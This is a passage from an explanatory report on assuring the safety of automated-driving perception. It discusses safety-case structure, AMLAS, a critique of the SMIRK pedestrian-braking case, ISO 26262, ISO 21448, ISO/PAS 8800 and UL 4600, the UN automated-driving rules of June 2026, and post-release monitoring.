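| Time the bus stays stopped | Take from the bus video | 10 to 120 seconds |
| Remote answer | Wrong | Right, wrong, none |
| Delay of the answer | Take from the log | 1 to 30 seconds |

Testing a few hundred Halton points over these ranges will show whether the failure occurs only in scenes close to the original. A search can then find the conditions at which the failure starts and stops, and random scenes weighted to match real bus encounters can be used to estimate how often it happens. That rate should include mistakes by remote assistants. Waymo's safety chief told a local television station that its vehicles meet thousands of school buses a week. If they met 4,000, asked for help with one in ten, and assistants wrongly cleared them to proceed in one in 200 of those cases, there would be two violations a week even with faultless driving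 software.

After a repair, the team draws new scenes from the same ranges and compares the old and new software on them. It also adds the January scene to the fixed regression set, along with some scenes in which a bus stays in place for two minutes. The team reruns this set whenever engineers change how the vehicle predicts what other road users will do.

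## Putting the evidence into a safety case and an approval

By this stage a team has a list of failures, a comparison with track runs, an estimated failure rate and some repairs, usually recorded in separate documents by different people. Whoever approves the vehicle needs to see how these results support the conclusion that it is safe enough, and which mistakes would undermine that conclusion. A safety case sets this out as a tree with the main claim at the top. The team splits that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly.

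Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as test results. The argument is the rule that connects the two, and it is easy to leave out because it seems obvious. For example, "The network passed 300,000 tests, so it is safe" gives no reason to think that the tests resemble conditions on the road.

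### A small safety case for the stopped car

Suppose again that the vehicle meets a stopped car in its lane once every ten miles, so a million miles contain 100,000 encounters. A very small safety case, with invented numbers, might look like this:

- Within its ODD, this version of the software hits a stopped car at most twice per million miles.
  - Planning, braking and hardware cause at most one of those collisions.
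  - The perception system breaks its detection requirement in at most 1 encounter in 100,000, so it causes at most one more.
    - Simulation: 300,000 approaches, drawn at random according to how often each situation occurs on the road, without a failure.
    - Track: 200 paired approaches, in which the simulator was never more than 4 metres too optimistic.
    - Restriction: the vehicle does not drive when the sun is lower than 10°, where the simulator is unreliable.

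The 300,000 approaches follow from the zero-failure bound, but somebody has to defend the figure of two collisions, because it doesn't come from any test. Human drivers have about four police-reportable crashes of all kinds per million miles, so allowing two of a single kind looks generous.

The perception claim also rests on assumptions, and the team should write down in advance what would defeat each of them.

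| Assumption | Support | What would defeat it | What the team then has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parameter list is complete | Crash databases, fleet logs, outside reviewers | A crash into a parked fire engine with flashing lights, which no test included | Add the lights and run new tests |
| The simulator is valid in this range | Paired track runs | A real approach in which the network misses a car that it finds in simulation | Narrow the valid range or raise the pass mark |
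| The exposure is known | A year of labelled recordings | Winter logs with twice as many wet roads | Run more wet approaches and recalculate |
| The perception requirement is strict enough for the planner | Closed-loop runs | A collision although perception met the requirement | Tighten the requirement |

The third column doubles as a list of things to watch for once the vehicle is on the road.

The assumption about the simulator is the hardest to support. The claim allows one failure in 100,000 encounters, but two hundred clean track runs can't even rule out one false pass in 100. The team has to rely on the simulator's small measured errors instead, and the safety case should present that reliance as a judgement, not a measurement.

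This structure also needs a testable perception claim, which is a problem for end-to-end systems without an object list. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a research model that drives from camera images and follows instructions in ordinary language. It argues that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones in nine situations, such as changing lanes and reversing. One goal in the safety case is that SimLingo processes the camera's information properly. That is hard to test separately when the only outputs are driving actions and text, since *ReactBench-AD* found that the actions and text can disagree. Most of the evidence for these systems therefore has to come from the behaviour of the whole vehicle.

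### The six stages of AMLAS

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a University of York method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a trained network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a written argument.

| Stage | Task | For the stopped car |
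|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide what the network must contribute to the vehicle's safety | Report a stopped car early enough to brake |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn that into something measurable | Detection from 51 m on a dry road, at most 2 m too far away |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the images | Enough dark cars on wet roads, with separate images for training, internal tests and verification |
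| 4. Learning | Train the network and select a version | Reasons for the choice of network and confidence threshold |
| 5. Verification | Test it on data that had no influence on training | Fresh scenes that the developers have not used |
| 6. Deployment | Install it and test the whole system | Closed-loop approaches with the real planner |

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If verification shows that the network misses dark cars on wet roads, the team may need to add training images or change the requirement.

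The first two stages supply the step that Salay and colleagues found missing from the safety arguments they reviewed, which links the vehicle's safety to the network's scores. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the vehicle needs to identify pedestrians at a crossing in their correct position from 50 metres away. For the network, this becomes a rule that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. This conversion can lose important parts of the original requirement. If a system estimates distance from the size of the box, an oversized box places the pedestrian slightly too close, which is the safer error. An undersized box places the pedestrian too far away, but the rule doesn't limit how small a box can be.

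AMLAS deliberately does not set the limit on acceptable risk, which has to come from the safety work on the whole vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues suggest existing systems, standards and the views of stakeholders as sources for it. In their argument for the network, they also explicitly assume that the vehicle's engineers gave it the right safety requirements. A team can therefore complete all six stages correctly for a network whose safety requirements are wrong.

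### SMIRK, a published example

Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a pedestrian emergency-braking system in a simulator so that they could publish a complete safety case for it. The case, presented in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, includes all 34 documents that AMLAS calls for.

SMIRK's radar calculates how soon the car would reach an object ahead. If the time is less than four seconds, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then checks whether the object resembles the training images. It compresses the picture to about a thirtieth of its size and tries to rebuild it, which works badly for anything unfamiliar. If the rebuilt picture is close enough to the original and the detection passes a few simple rules, such as one that rejects pedestrians in mid-air, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

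A workshop identified two hazards: failing to detect a pedestrian, and braking for something that isn't there. The team judged that if the system missed a pedestrian, the driver could usually brake instead, but that the driver could do nothing if the car suddenly braked by itself. This helps explain why the requirements allow far fewer false detections than misses.

SMIRK's ODD is an easy one. The car travels at up to 70 km/h on a rural road, on a clear day with the sun overhead, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The scenes varied the pedestrian's speed, direction and distance in 616 combinations, for each of eight simulated people. Another 100 scenes showed cones, cubes and other shapes that SMIRK should ignore. The weather and light stayed the same, apart from moving clouds.

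Borg and colleagues trained the network on three of the eight people, used two for internal tests and kept three for verification, so memorising a particular figure would not have helped the network in verification. Engineers from a company that had not helped train the network ran the verification, and the table gives their results.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
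|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The figures in the first two rows are calculated over all images, including some without a pedestrian, but the network alone found 99.9% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. The largest position error was 13 centimetres, against a limit of 50.

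Borg and colleagues' own figures show that SMIRK fails at least one of its written requirements with or without its anomaly detector, although they conclude that it meets them all. One requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the table in which they judge the results uses 3%. The network exceeds the 1% limit with the detector. Without the detector, it stays within that limit but makes twice as many false detections as allowed.

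SMIRK also missed one of the three people in the verification images too often, which the averages do not show. Within 80 metres, the network alone made 330 false detections, about half of them pyramids and the rest children with badly fitting boxes. The anomaly detector removed nearly all of these, but it also rejected real pedestrians in 2,762 images, all within 50 metres. In 2,546 of those images the pedestrian was the same man, a road worker. From the published counts, SMIRK missed him in 8% to 9% of the images within 50 metres, above the 7% limit. Nobody in the training images wore work clothes, which is probably why the detector treated him as an anomaly. Borg and colleagues checked one group separately to show that the limits held for the hardest case, but they chose the children, whom SMIRK missed in less than 1% of images within 50 metres.

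This could be worse on the road because SMIRK is designed to treat an object that it has rejected once as an anomaly for the rest of the approach. A single wrong rejection may be enough to stop it from braking for the road worker at all. The relevant measure is therefore the share of approaches with at least one rejection, which may be well above the share of images rejected.

The team next tested the complete system in 25 scenes with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape, then repeated the scenes with every numerical setting changed at random by up to 10%. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. But only eight of those runs included the road worker, and a system that failed to brake for him on a quarter of its approaches would still have a 10% chance of passing all eight.

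The 25 scenes can't cover every pair of values, although Borg and colleagues state that they do. Six people and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and each scene contains only one of them. The published list includes 21 of these pairs and leaves out, for example, the road worker walking straight towards the car or straight away from it.

A scene counted as passed if SMIRK began to brake, even if the car then hit the pedestrian. This happened in two scenes. In one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away. The car was travelling at 16 m/s and hit them at 15.99 m/s. Had it braked at 6 m/s² from the start, it would have hit them at about 8 m/s. Something in the radar or the brakes must have acted late, but the recorded delay was zero because it covered only the time between the radar's alarm and the order to brake.

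Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The simulator contains only what somebody has added, so the network was shown very few objects that could be mistaken for a person in real camera images. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature. The team took the 93% limit from an example in the AMLAS guidance, although it checked in its own tests that the figure worked for SMIRK. They have not analysed how the argument would apply to a real vehicle, and they warn that nobody should ever install SMIRK in one. The 208,884 verification images also provide less evidence than the same number of independent images would, because they come from fewer than 1,900 scenes and three people.

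None of this makes SMIRK a bad safety case by the field's standards. Outsiders can see the results for the road worker only because the team published its counts for each group. An approval authority should ask any manufacturer for the same breakdown.

### What the standards add

Several standards apply to the same vehicle, and each covers a different way in which it could come to hit the stopped car.

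ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable or a memory error that deletes a detected car from the object list. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development has to be. The standard does not cover a network that misses a dark car on a wet road while every part works as designed.

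ISO 21448 covers harm of that kind as "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The dark car on the wet road starts as an unknown hazardous scenario. It becomes known when a search finds it and stops being hazardous after a successful repair. The team has to show that the vehicle now meets its requirements in known hazardous scenarios. It also has to search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the vehicle is to encounter one that the search missed. Falsification suits the known and newly found scenarios, while the estimate requires random tests and road driving.

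ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for components that contain AI. It extends the approach of the other two standards to matters such as training data, requirements on the trained model and checks after release. UL 4600 covers the safety case itself. It requires a complete argument, an independent assessment of that argument, and indicators that would show after release if a claim was wrong. It does not prescribe a test method or a pass mark.

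| Standard | Question about the stopped car | What varied simulation can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What if something breaks? | Runs with injected faults, such as a frozen camera image |
| ISO 21448 | What if nothing breaks and the network still misses it? | Counterexamples, repairs and random tests |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Were the data and tests good enough for this network? | Results for each group, such as dark cars on wet roads |
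| UL 4600 | Is the argument complete, and how would anyone notice that it is wrong? | The list of assumptions and what would defeat them |

The four govern how a team arrives at an acceptable miss rate and defends it, but none specifies what that rate should be for a stopped car.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which authorities approve a type of vehicle before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

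According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), an automated vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer must show this through simulation, track tests and road trials. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists further requirements. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks, for the vehicle's whole life. Its test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria. The vehicle must record safety data, and the manufacturer must monitor and report how it performs after release.

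The safety case ties these duties together. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft, contrasts this approach with a single bright-line measure of performance. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs (*Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

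An amendment to the GTR, dated two weeks before the vote, requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). For the stopped car, these would include the 10° limit on sun height. The new ISO/PAS 34506 can help manufacturers produce this evidence.

Assessors can also run their own tests to check the manufacturer's results. Under drafting material on GlobalAutoRegs, they would vary the starting conditions, parameter ranges and environmental assumptions inside the ODD, at its boundary and sometimes beyond it. This is sensible because a manufacturer that knows the exact test scenes can train its network on them, and an assessor might detect this by moving the stopped car 40 centimetres.

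How strict the rules are in practice will depend on how authorities interpret them, because two authorities that read "credible" differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same simulator. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a companion text that explains the rules with examples, including on the credibility of simulation.

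Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026. It will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by 30 January 2027. It would enter into force on the day of its adoption, except in countries that have objected or have given notice that they don't intend to apply it from that date. UN News and Connected Automated Driving reported that the new rules would probably take effect about a month after the vote, which does not match the notice for No. 185.

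The GTR, by contrast, does not bind manufacturers directly. A country that voted for it has to put it through its own rule-making process but is free to decide the outcome. At a meeting in January, the American representative said the United States would publish the draft for public comment. China's representative described a more detailed national regulation based on the draft.

### Whether testing the whole vehicle is enough

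The European Union has had its own approval rules for automated driving since 2022. According to its preamble, Regulation 2022/1426 covers parameters for traffic scenarios, criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains, and data that manufacturers must report once their vehicles are in use.

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that this framework never resolves the uncertainty about how such vehicles behave. He notes that nobody can fully inspect a driving system or verify in a laboratory what it will do among other road users. In his analysis, regulators responded by limiting where the vehicle may drive, testing the behaviour of the whole system instead of the workings of its parts, and moving much of the testing onto public roads and into the period after sale. He concludes that testing and use are no longer separate, and that the public have become subjects in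 an experiment that keeps being extended.

One reason to test the whole vehicle is that a component's score can be a poor guide to safety. In tests by Sadeghi and colleagues, a planner crashed despite almost perfect perception. Some of the SMIRK detections counted as false were of children, for whom braking would have been right. A whole-vehicle test also works for any design, including end-to-end systems that have no perception output to score, and it doesn't require an authority to understand each manufacturer's network.

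But a whole-vehicle test gives only one result per scene, and the vehicle may pass for the wrong reason. If it stops for the parked car only because the radar detected what the camera missed, the test hides a weakness that will matter when spray blocks the radar. Each run also takes substantial resources, so the number of scenes stays small. Testing SMIRK's network alone on 208,884 images pointed to the problem with the road worker, which the 25 whole-system scenes had not revealed. An authority that accepts only whole-vehicle results gives up the evidence that is easiest to collect in bulk. It can avoid this by asking for both kinds of results, and for an explanation whenever they disagree.

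Regulators respond to the charge of experimenting on the public by arguing that no test before release could settle whether these vehicles are safe. Some failures are too rare to show up in any feasible number of track runs, and others involve conditions that nobody listed. A regulator can either keep the vehicles off the road indefinitely, while human drivers go on crashing, or admit them under restrictions and monitor them closely. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the duty to report critical and significant occurrences as a feedback loop for the regulator.

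How much this protects the public depends on the size of each step. Suppose an undetected fault makes a vehicle hit a stopped car ten times per million miles. A trial fleet of 50 vehicles that drives 100,000 miles a month would have about one such collision a month, and the fault would cause only one if the operator suspended service after the first. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter would have nearly 40 in a week. But if the fault causes only one collision in 10 million miles, the trial fleet would take about eight years to reveal it. A small first step therefore exposes common faults after few collisions, but rare faults are likely to appear only once the fleet is large, which is the continuing experiment that Eriksson describes.

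Monitoring also has to work, and the possible gaps in Tesla's crash data and the school-bus violations that followed Waymo's recall are reasons to doubt that it does. The vehicle also puts people at risk who, unlike its passengers, didn't choose to use it, such as children getting off a school bus. An approval that relies on monitoring is much easier to defend if it names in advance the events that will force the operator to slow down, withdraw from certain conditions or stop, and if the operator doesn't make that decision alone.
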